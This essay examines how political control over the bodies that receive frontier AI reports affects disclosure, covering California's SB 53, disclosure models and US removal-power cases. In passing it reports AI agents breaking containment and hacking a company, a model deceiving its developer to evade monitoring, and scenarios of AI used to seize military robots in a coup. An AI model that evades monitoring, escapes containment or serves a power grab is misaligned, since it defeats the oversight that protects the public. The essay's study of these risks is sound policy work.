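# Independence of AI Regulators from Political Leadership and the Value of Frontier AI Reports

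## What AI developers report, to whom, and what independence means

In frontier AI reporting, companies that train the most capable AI systems tell public bodies how dangerous those systems may be, what has gone wrong with them and what the companies are doing about it. Laws usually define a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model using more than a set amount of computation. In California, the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. Reporting began largely as promises to governments. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had turned parts of it into law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The European Union has its own duties for general-purpose models.

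*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind the California version. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The political leadership (a president, governor, minister or commissioner) may be able to dismiss the head of the body that receives a report, give that person orders, or stop the body from publishing. The recipient's freedom from such pressure affects the report's value.

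### Four kinds of report

An incident report describes something that has already happened. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
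- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. European reports are more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role, the harm done, and a root cause analysis. They have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, and must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

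High reporting thresholds exclude some real incidents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in California's view, the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These assessments matter because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Cal OES receives the summaries and the incident reports confidentially, through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The developer chooses which parts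 of the full assessment to summarize, and a recipient without the skill or authority to ask for the rest learns only about those parts.

Published safety frameworks are general rules that a company sets for itself. They state which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company will do when a model reaches them, how it protects the weights, and when it brings in outside assessors. They are not addressed to any one recipient, so anyone can use them. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, checked OpenAI's newest releases against the company's commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. The group found the assessments missing and said that OpenAI may have broken California's law, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The group could make this check without any official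 receiving, reading or releasing anything. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, companies may redact what they publish, but they must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

In government testing, officials produce the finding themselves and the developer supplies access to the model. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Test results differ importantly from the other three kinds of report because, if a model turns out to be an unusually good hacking tool, the first officials to know are employed by a government that may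 want to use it.

### Who receives them

Recipients fall into four types. The first is an executive department, whose political head the president or governor can normally remove at will, meaning for any reason or none. California's emergency office is close to this type. The second is a standards agency, a technical body that develops measurements and tests, usually inside an executive department. One example is CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was founded as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and renamed again in 2026. The third is the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The fourth is an independent commission, which has several members with fixed terms. Traditionally, they come from more than one party and have for-cause protection, a legal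 rule that allows dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty.

Early proposals paid little attention to these differences. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) named four qualities that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. By independence they meant the "incentives and motivation to systematically and impartially execute policy responses". Their list of suitable American recipients included the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, both of which serve the president directly. Including them makes sense if the aim is impartial treatment of AI companies, but much less sense if the recipient may one day have to contradict the president. This distinction has since become relevant in practice. In November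 2026, ABC News described CAISI's staff as reporting to the White House (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

### Five steps from report to check

A report restrains nobody by arriving. Five things have to happen, and a political superior has some way of interfering with each.

| Step | What the recipient does | How a political superior can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Accepts the report through a secure channel | Close the channel, leave it unstaffed, or send reports to a political office instead |
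| Record | Files the report so that it outlasts the staff who read it | Keep findings off paper, or let files disappear in a reorganisation |
| Assessment | Judges whether the report is true and how serious it is | Remove the experts, cut their budget, or dictate the conclusion |
| Disclosure | Passes the report or its own findings to legislators, courts or the public | Refuse clearance, classify the material, or delay |
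| Action | Investigates, seeks a penalty, or gives others the grounds to do so | Order the body not to proceed, or overturn its decision |

Interference with disclosure is probably the hardest kind to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether an official suppressed a report or no company ever sent one. Cancelling an investigation or dismissing a director leaves at least some evidence.

Current law is also weakest at this step. California's emergency office must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to pass them to the legislature, which exempted them from the state's public-records law. CalMatters (2025) noted that the transparency measures do not provide full public visibility, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* described the consequences of the reports as unclear. Legislators will receive an anonymised summary each year, with the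 first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help future attackers, and Kolt and colleagues count such "information hazards" among the main obstacles to reporting. Confidential disclosure to a legislative committee would address much of this concern while still informing people the executive does not employ.

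### The developer and the government as targets

Reports can help restrain both AI developers and the government. If an official reads that a company has skipped its own safety tests, for example, the state can sue. Political leaders may well want the suit to succeed, although they may also want to protect a company they regard as a national asset. The government itself buys AI systems, tests them, and can use them for surveillance, policing and war. For reports to restrain the government, the recipient has to produce information that could embarrass or limit its own superiors.

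Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most developed argument for taking this second target seriously. It identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with advanced AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove that constraint if their developers make them loyal to one person, or if only a few officials have access to the strongest capabilities.

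Several of their scenarios begin inside an elected government. In one, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first, and replaces staff with it despite resignations and press outcry. In another, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds, and the president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking capabilities to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, the president uses these capabilities to seize control of the military's robots and disbands the legislature. In a third, a head of state with exclusive access to AI strategists wins landslide elections, has opponents watched and prosecuted, and stages a cyberattack that investigators attribute to a foreign power, then uses the attack to justify emergency rule.

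In the case of the hacked robots, somebody would probably have measured the model's hacking ability before the president used it, so a safety report could include the test result. If the only readers were officials whom the president could dismiss, the legislature would learn of the capability too late to respond. The paper therefore proposes that developers share such information with many parties: their own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

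These scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. The paper also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that removal is harder when other powerful actors would lose by it, and that some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a case for an independent recipient that does not depend on a coup. Contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data from government use, so the companies cannot police that use. Legislatures often lack access and expertise, and much of the activity is secret. The remaining check is officials who might refuse an unlawful order, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024, and AI may replace those officials.

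Existing reports cover little of governments' own use of AI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and CalMatters pointed out that the law does not apply to the systems governments use to profile people or score them for benefits and fraud. A developer's report can still check a government indirectly by informing outsiders of what a model can do and sometimes who has access to it, but only if that information reaches people outside the executive branch.

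### Formal and actual independence

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define an agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes day-to-day decisions without politicians' threats or inducements and without regard to their preferences. Formal independence is the part that lawmakers write into rules on terms of office, removal, budget, and freedom from instruction. Actual independence is how independently the agency behaves in practice. For an agency that receives AI reports, the test is whether it will reach and publish a conclusion that its political leadership dislikes.

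Political leaders have six main ways to influence such a body. The bluntest is dismissal, which also puts pressure on the people who keep their jobs. Appointment is slower but harder to dispute later, since a head who already shares the leaders' aims needs no orders. Leaders can also tell the body what to examine or drop. They can cut its budget, which for AI testing means losing both engineers and computing power. They can require it to get clearance before publishing. They can also merge it, move it or change its mission, without dismissing anyone by name.

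Scholars who score regulators' independence count most of these. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index that covers terms, appointment, dismissal, the power to overturn decisions, the source of the budget, and control over staff and internal organisation. The index has no separate item for whether a regulator needs clearance to publish. This omission hardly matters for a body that sets electricity prices, but it is serious for one whose main product is information, because a testing centre could score well on the index and still be unable to release a finding.

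An agency's independence in practice often differs from its independence in law. Ministers in Commonwealth countries commonly hold broad statutory powers that nobody expects them to use routinely, so an agency there may be freer than its statute suggests. Elsewhere, politicians are used to ignoring inconvenient provisions. Politicians also have reasons not to interfere. Hanretty and Koop mention the fear of criticism and the convenience of having somebody else to blame.

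Statistical evidence is mixed on how much formal independence, meaning independence set out in law, matters for independence in practice. Maggetti's comparison of 16 European regulators, which Gilardi and Maggetti reproduce, found only a weak link. The regression slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. Hanretty and Koop studied agencies in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries and found that formal independence does matter, as do the rule of law and the number of "veto players", meaning actors whose agreement a government needs in order to act.

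Their larger sample deserves more weight than 16 cases, but they had to use a cruder measure to get it. They inferred actual independence from the turnover of chief executives, using two numbers. The first is the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of agency head within six months. The second is one divided by the average tenure in years, so an average tenure of five years gives a score of 0.2. An agency head who survives every change of government by never displeasing anyone would count as independent on both numbers, and that is the case to worry about for AI reports.

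Independence from politicians is also different from independence from industry, and increasing one can reduce the other. Gilardi's index treats a regulator as more independent of government if its money comes from elsewhere, such as fees on the firms it regulates, but those fees may give the firms influence over it. Even without fees, AI testers in a voluntary scheme have a similar reason to keep a developer content, because it can stop providing its models.

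Gilardi and Maggetti measure an agency's independence in practice partly by the "revolving door", the movement of staff between the agency and the parties it should be independent of. The pool of AI policy experts is small enough that some of this movement is hard to avoid. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report on California's law now works at the California emergency office that receives developers' reports, another works at Anthropic, and a third works at OpenAI.

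## Theory: how the power to dismiss changes what happens to a report

A government that sets up an independent agency deliberately gives up control. This is odd, because politicians usually prefer to delegate to people who share their goals, which political scientists call the "ally principle". The most common explanation is that independence makes a government's promises believable.

### Delegation as a credible promise

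Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, uses monetary policy to illustrate the problem. A government promises to keep inflation low, but before an election it sees that looser policy would help employment. Businesses and workers expect this and adjust in advance, so inflation rises but employment does not. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, describes a similar problem in privatised utilities. Once a company has spent money it cannot recover on pipes or power stations, politicians may be tempted to hold prices below cost. Companies that foresee this will invest too little.

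Handing the decision to an agency solves the problem only if several conditions hold. Leaders' preferences must shift over time, and others must be able to anticipate the shift. The policy must also depend on people whom the government cannot simply coerce, a condition that Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, takes from Majone. The agency must not face the same temptation as the politicians, and the politicians must have no way to influence its decisions. A power to dismiss the agency's head directly violates this last condition.

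These papers are about banks and utilities, but the pattern also applies to AI reports. Before anything has gone wrong, a president gains by promising that the public will hear about serious incidents. After an incident involving the government's own AI system or a company the president has championed, the president may prefer that the public not hear about it, and an official whom the president can dismiss at will has reason to prefer the same.

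Independence adds little credibility if leaders can easily take it back. In the research on central banks that Gilardi reviews, Germany's Bundesbank was more sensitive to political pressure when the veto players had similar preferences, because they could then more easily agree to curb the bank. Gilardi's comparison of Western European countries found that central banks have more formal independence where there are many veto players, while regulatory agencies have more where there are few. In countries with few veto players, legal protection for regulators may be compensating for the lack of political obstacles. But this also means that regulators tend to have the strongest formal protection where a government could most easily repeal it.

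Leaders may also delegate to constrain their successors. Gilardi found that regulators' formal independence rises with the risk that a coalition with different preferences will replace the government. On this logic, a government that expects to lose office has the most reason to create an independent body to receive AI reports.

### How much an official passes on

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a "sender" who advises a "receiver", who then makes a decision that affects both. Only the sender knows the facts, which lie on a single scale. Both sides know how far their interests differ. The sender can say anything without penalty, so a message proves nothing by itself. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which band of the scale the truth falls in. Advice is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later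 corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. An official learns how severe an AI incident is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and advises a legislature. The legislature wants its response to equal the severity. To please the president, the official wants a response weaker than that by a fixed amount. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants.

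- If the amount is 0.02, the official can credibly distinguish up to five levels of severity.
- If it is 0.1, only two messages survive, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The legislature answers each with the average of its band, 0.35 or 0.85. An official who has seen an incident of exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between them, and so has no reason to prefer either message.
- If it is 0.25 or more, the legislature learns nothing from the official's advice.

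Under the model, leaders also have a defensible reason to appoint allies. An AI adviser who shares the president's aims can speak frankly to the president, who then makes better-informed decisions. Legislators and the public learn less from that adviser when their interests conflict with the president's. The ally principle depends on the leader being able to identify allies and on the candidates being otherwise equally able, neither of which is certain in a field with few experts.

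Choosing honest people does not fully solve the problem either. In a laboratory experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found that experts pandered to the decision-maker's existing preference even when everyone knew the experts were unbiased, and that decision-makers in turn discounted the advice.

AI reports often come with logs and test results, which are harder to invent than advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of free talk from models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The standard result for verifiable disclosure is that an official who is known to hold a report does better by publishing it unless it contains the worst possible news, because people will assume the worst if the official refuses. This result does not hold if outsiders do not know whether a report exists, as is usually the case with confidential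 incident reports.

### The official's choice

Another invented official holds a report that would embarrass the president. The official values disclosing it at 1, counting professional duty, reputation and concern for the public, and values keeping the job at 5. The official discloses the report if the value of disclosing it is greater than the chance of dismissal multiplied by the value of the job.

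With a 50% chance of dismissal, the official's expected loss is 2.5, so silence is the better choice. The expected loss falls to 0.25 if the chance is 5%, and disclosure becomes better. Disclosure is the better choice whenever the chance is below 20%. A for-cause rule can therefore work without making dismissal impossible, if it brings the risk below the official's threshold.

In the 50% case, the president never has to dismiss anybody. The official stays silent and keeps the job, so there is no order or resignation letter for a journalist to find. One public dismissal elsewhere in government could also keep officials silent if it makes them think their own jobs are at greater risk. Besley and Prat similarly argue in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* that a government can influence the news without any censorship, through a "cozy" relationship with the media.

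The example assumes that the official knows the risk, weighs it calmly, and faces no penalty for silence. The numbers also differ between people. An AI engineer with several job offers might lose only 1 if dismissed, and would disclose even at a 50% risk, while an ally of the president might value disclosure at only 0.2, and would stay silent even at a 5% risk. Protection from dismissal therefore does much less to encourage disclosure if the president can fill the post with allies.

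### What silence tells outsiders

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and outsiders learn of one only if the recipient publishes it. The recipient never publishes an incident that didn't happen. These numbers are also invented.

Suppose the body receives a report of a serious incident in 20% of years, or 200 years out of 1,000. If it would publish 90% of these reports, it would publish 180, and outsiders would hear nothing in the other 820 years, 20 of which had an incident. Outsiders who hear nothing in a given year should therefore lower their estimate of the probability of an incident from 20% to about 2.4%. If the body would publish only 20%, outsiders would hear nothing in 960 years, 160 of which had an incident, so they should lower their estimate only to about 17%.

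| Share of serious incidents the body would publish | Probability of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 55% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 20% |

The 55% row also describes outsiders who think the body is equally likely to publish 90% or 20%. Doubt about a body's independence can thus remove much of the value of its silence, even if the body still publishes 90%.

Misplaced trust in a recipient is worse than known political control, which at least prompts people to look elsewhere. If the recipient's publication rate falls from 90% to 20% and nobody notices, outsiders will believe that a quiet year carries a 2.4% risk when the true figure is about seven times as high.

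Suppression can hurt leaders as well. In *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024), an evaluator judges an agent who can hide bad news. The evaluator and a good agent are both worse off when censorship is possible. A bad agent may be worse off too, because it cannot credibly promise not to censor and so loses the post sooner when no news arrives. In *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015), a ruler fears that bad news will cause a revolt. The ruler would gain by committing to censor slightly less, because citizens would then find an absence of news more reassuring.

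A leader could therefore want an independent recipient for selfish reasons. But the result covers only a slight reduction in censorship, not full openness, and it depends on citizens understanding how much the ruler censors. It also applies to what the ruler expects to gain before the news arrives. Once a damaging report comes in, the leader will again be tempted to bury it, and so needs a rule that is hard to break.

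### What developers choose to report

In Gilardi's account of the credibility problem, rational people anticipate what policymakers will do later and adjust to it now. A developer deciding how much to tell a government is much like the utility company deciding whether to build, because it cannot take the information back. An administration that has promised confidentiality could later leak the report to damage a company it dislikes, or pass an account of a model's hacking skills to agencies that want to use them.

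The law can require a developer to send a report, but making the developer report candidly is much harder. A company that fears its report will be misused can run fewer tests, describe the results in broad terms, or judge that a borderline event falls below the reporting threshold. Sobel and Crawford's model also predicts that reports at this earlier stage become vaguer as the interests of the company and the recipient diverge.

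A developer that expects suppression may see little point in carefully preparing a report that nobody will act on, particularly if rivals' failures will also stay hidden. But most companies dislike bad publicity, and some might tell a recipient more if they are confident that it will never publish. A politically controlled body could therefore receive franker reports about companies while giving the public less information. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the models do not settle.

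Poor reporting also limits what an independent recipient can achieve. Suppose that developers in the example above report only half of serious incidents. A body that publishes 90% of the reports it receives then reveals only 45% of serious incidents. If it publishes nothing, the probability that a serious incident occurred is still about 12%, five times the figure under full reporting.

### Commissioners from the minority party

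A commission with several members can reveal information even if most of them would prefer to suppress it. Members from outside the president's party have a political motive to disclose a report that embarrasses the president. If such a member values disclosure at 3 and would still lose 5 from dismissal, the highest risk of dismissal worth taking rises to 60%.

Suppose the majority would publish 20% of serious incidents, and one dissenter would reveal half of the rest. The public then learns of 60% of serious incidents. If it hears nothing, the probability that one occurred falls to about 9%, compared with 17% without the dissenter. The dissenter could reveal incidents without winning a vote, through a written dissent, a letter to a legislative committee or a request for a hearing, although confidentiality rules may limit what these can contain.

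Partisan members may also exaggerate, so listeners will discount some of what they say. They are most useful when they can point to a document or when they raise no objection. If a member who would gain by attacking the government has read the file and doesn't object, that is fairly good evidence that it contains nothing terrible.

This works only if minority members are in office, see the reports, and have enough protection to speak. A president can prevent this by dismissing them or leaving their seats empty. A commission whose members are all from one party may still bring expertise and continuity, but it loses the people with the strongest incentive to contradict the president.

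### The case for political control

Voters can remove a president and cannot remove a commissioner, which makes the power to dismiss a form of democratic accountability. Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, developed this argument after working in Bill Clinton's White House and before joining the Supreme Court. (Whether the US Constitution requires presidential control is a separate legal question.)

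She argues that if the president does not direct an agency, career staff, interest groups or congressional committees will have more influence over it. Committee members seldom represent the country as a whole, while the president has a national constituency and gets the blame when government fails. Presidents are also visible, whereas few voters could name the head of an AI testing centre, let alone judge that person's work.

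This matters for AI because many decisions about risk are not purely technical. Scientists can estimate whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. But deciding how much danger to accept in return for better medicines, or for a lead over a rival country, requires value judgments, and Kagan argues that experts have neither a democratic mandate nor special competence to make them. An official who doesn't have to stand for election may still affect the result of one by releasing an alarming assessment just before the vote.

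The revolving door between regulators and AI companies is a further objection to independent experts. Suppose a commissioner hopes to join one of these companies and would lose 1 by publishing a report that damages it. Protection from dismissal gives the commissioner no reason to publish. A president who wants the report published can threaten dismissal, which works if the commissioner believes that staying silent carries more than a 20% chance of losing the job. At-will removal can therefore increase disclosure when a report would damage a company and the president wants it published.

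Speed is another advantage of presidential control. If thieves take a model's weights, the government may have to coordinate police, intelligence agencies and network operators within hours. A president can give orders to all the executive agencies involved. A commission may need a majority vote before it acts, and even then it can only ask most of those agencies for help. Kagan uses Alexander Hamilton's word "energy" for this ability to act, and adds that a central authority can compare risks across agencies that would otherwise each consider only their own. An official close to the president can also get a warning read.

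Independence from ministers does not guarantee openness either. Majone cites a complaint that Britain's new utility regulators kept crucial facts from the public, including whether prices were reasonable in relation to costs. Parliament supervised them loosely, and the law gave them an incentive not to explain their decisions. He recommends stronger accountability rather than less independence, with duties to give reasons, public participation and review by the courts.

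These objections are serious, and they rule out the claim that an independent body is always better. How strong they are depends on which decision the leader controls. Kagan's case for accountability requires voters to know what the president has done. She accepts that a president who gives direction in secret has more freedom to serve narrow interests, and for that reason she prefers Clinton's public directives to Ronald Reagan's more confidential methods. A president who suppresses a safety report withholds the evidence voters need to judge the president's conduct.

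Two cases in Majone's paper illustrate the difference. Germany's economics minister overruled the Federal Cartel Office's decision against a merger between Daimler-Benz and MBB. The minister took visible responsibility for disagreeing with the experts, and people could compare the two decisions. In Britain, the first head of the National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. If the allegation is true, the pressure was meant to keep the disagreement from becoming visible.

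Kagan also sets limits on presidential direction. She sees "no good reason for a President to displace or ignore purely scientific determinations" and would bar presidents from directing prosecutions. Her argument therefore supports letting an elected leader decide what to do about a dangerous model much more strongly than it supports letting the leader change the test result or keep it secret.

### Could mandatory publication replace independence?

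If officials withhold reports because they are afraid to publish them, a legislature could take the decision away from them. It could require developers to publish their reports directly, or require the recipient to release each one within a fixed period. Either rule would leave the leader in control of policy, which should satisfy some supporters of political accountability.

A publication duty makes silence risky for the official as well. The official in the earlier example faces a 50% chance of dismissal for disclosing, for a net result of minus 1.5. If breaking the publication law would lower the official's result by 5 when discovered, silence is worse than disclosure once the chance of discovery exceeds 30%, even though the president can still dismiss the official at will.

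Outsiders would struggle to discover that an official had hidden a confidential incident report, because they cannot see that it arrived. By contrast, the Midas Project could check OpenAI's published assessments because the company's model releases were public. A public log giving the date and broad category of every report received would help a great deal. Outsiders would know that each report existed, and an official who wanted to hide one would have to falsify the log, which is riskier than saying nothing.

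Security exceptions are a harder problem because somebody has to decide what to withhold. If the president's appointee makes that decision alone, much of the old discretion returns. A court, a legislative committee or an independent reviewer could check the exceptions, but each of these would again rely on some form of independence.

Publication also does not ensure that an assessment is honest. A developer's published report may be incomplete or wrong, and readers will often lack the model access they need to check it. When a government does the testing, a political leader can cancel the test or soften the conclusion before there is a report to publish. Mandatory publication may make developers more guarded, because competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers will be able to read what they write.

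For routine documents such as safety frameworks, a duty to publish could provide most of the benefit of an independent recipient. It would provide less of that benefit for incident reports, and least for test results, whose value depends on the official's judgment. The legislature must also find someone to enforce the duty who does not answer to the leader with something to hide.

### Predictions

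The models would be of little use if they fitted any outcome. They imply several things that evidence could contradict:

- Officials whom leaders can dismiss at will should publish fewer findings that damage those leaders than protected officials do. The gap should narrow, or reverse, when a finding damages only a company. Similar rates of disclosure in both kinds of body would count against the theory.
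- After leaders dismiss one official, others in similar posts should publish less, later or in vaguer language, even without any order to do so. Unchanged output would suggest that officials care less about dismissal than the example assumes.
- Removing minority-party members should reduce public dissent and make unwelcome information slower to emerge. If leaks or legislative inquiries bring it out just as quickly, those members matter less than the theory implies.
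- Documents that the law requires officials to publish on a fixed date should suffer less from political pressure than findings they may release at their discretion.
- If Kagan's case holds for AI, bodies under open political direction should respond faster to incidents and favour industry less than independent commissions do. Leaders should also pay some political price when they visibly override expert findings.
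- Developers should report less candidly after a government misuses their information. This is the hardest prediction to test, because researchers would need to know what the companies left out.

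## US court rulings on the president's power to dismiss regulators

For 90 years, Congress could protect members of federal commissions from dismissal and expect the courts to enforce the protection, but for most regulators it no longer can. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss at will members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The decision leaves some room for Congress to protect members of bodies that hold no executive power. Whether an AI body could qualify depends on a century of earlier cases.

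### From a postmaster to the FTC

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Apart from impeachment, the Constitution contains no rule on removing executive officials. The First Congress debated this gap in 1789, when it created the first departments, and worded the new laws on the assumption that the president already had the power to remove such officials.

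The Supreme Court considered the question in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the Court, upheld the dismissal. He reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, and so must be able to choose assistants and remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible".

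Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court upheld the limit on removal, reasoning that the FTC held no part of the executive power. It said the commission acted partly as a court and partly as a legislature when it brought charges against companies, and as an assistant to Congress when it investigated a subject and reported its findings to Congress.

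The justices also gave the practical reason that a person who holds office at somebody else's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Economists use the same reasoning in models of officials who stay silent. Congress later created dozens of agencies modeled on the FTC.

### How the exception shrank

The Supreme Court gradually reclassified the FTC's kinds of work as executive. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it held that lawsuits to enforce the law are executive, and in 1983 it said the same of rules that govern private conduct. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it accepted that the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

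*Morrison* nevertheless upheld protection from dismissal for another kind of official, an independent counsel who investigated alleged crimes by senior members of the government. Seven of the eight justices who took part found that the protection would not stop the president from performing constitutional duties. The counsel was an "inferior officer", one who works under a more senior official. This is the removal case closest to the situation of an AI official whose findings might embarrass the White House.

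Three later decisions favored the president's power to dismiss officials. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) struck down a double layer of protection for members of a board that oversees auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss them only for cause, and the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. *Seila Law* (2020) ended protection from dismissal without cause for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended that rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts.

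Multi-member commissions still looked safe after *Seila Law*. In that case, Chief Justice John Roberts, who would write the *Slaughter* opinion six years later, even suggested that Congress could fix the bureau's defect by turning it into a multi-member commission.

### The dismissals of 2025

Since beginning his second term in January 2025, Donald Trump has dismissed dozens of commissioners protected by for-cause removal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The administration argued that the rules were unconstitutional, and mostly did not accuse the commissioners of misconduct. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

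Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, won a district court order reinstating her. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. The Supreme Court then suspended it, along with a similar order for Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the integrity of the civil service. The justices thought both boards probably exercised "considerable executive power". They also judged that the government risked more harm if a dismissed official kept using that power than a wrongly dismissed official did by waiting for a final ruling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains.

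The same order distinguished the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan called this a "puzzle" because, in her view, the central bank's independence had the same legal basis as the two boards'.

In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the district court. The D.C. Circuit again refused to intervene, because *Humphrey's Executor* had concerned the FTC itself. The Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement and took the case before the appeals court had ruled. ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* reported that the justices declined to hear Wilcox's and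 Harris's appeals alongside Slaughter's case.

The final ruling came 15 months after Slaughter's dismissal, and the Supreme Court's order kept her out of office for more than half of that time. A president who dismissed an official for publishing an AI incident report could therefore lose in court and still keep the official out of office for as long as the incident mattered.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

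Roberts argues that the framers gave executive power to one person so that voters would know whom to blame. In his view, officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, and voters cannot fairly hold the president responsible for what they do unless the president can remove them. He adds that commissions free of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and quotes Kagan's *Presidential Administration* in support. Kagan joined the dissent. Her positions are consistent, because a person can think presidential control is wise and also think that the Constitution lets Congress choose otherwise.

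The Supreme Court majority declined to define executive power in full. Under its working test, an agency's power is executive if the agency carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The FTC met this test because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases in-house, and sues for penalties that have run into the billions of dollars. The Court said the only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that still stands is its observation that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the president's removal power. It overruled anything else that might have been left of the decision.

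Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed but wrote separately to warn about the result. Congress had given commissions the power to write rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, possibly because it believed that presidents would not control them. The president now controls all of these powers. Gorsuch points out that a business that has displeased the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution by a third. AI developers have the same reason to worry, because a company that reports a serious failure to one federal body is giving the information to a president who directs most of the others. This may make its report less candid.

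Gorsuch also listed means of control that do not depend on dismissal. For decades, presidents have used the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs to review executive agencies' most economically significant proposals. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended this review to many independent agencies. If an AI commission drafted rules on what developers must report, the White House could probably review the draft even if the president could not dismiss the commissioners. Such review would affect definitions and deadlines more readily than the wording of a single finding.

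Gorsuch notes in a footnote that the statutes for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission have no for-cause rule, but presidents had generally treated their members as protected. Before 2026, then, a commission could be independent by custom without formal protection. That custom is unlikely to outlast a ruling that such protection would be unconstitutional even if a statute provided it.

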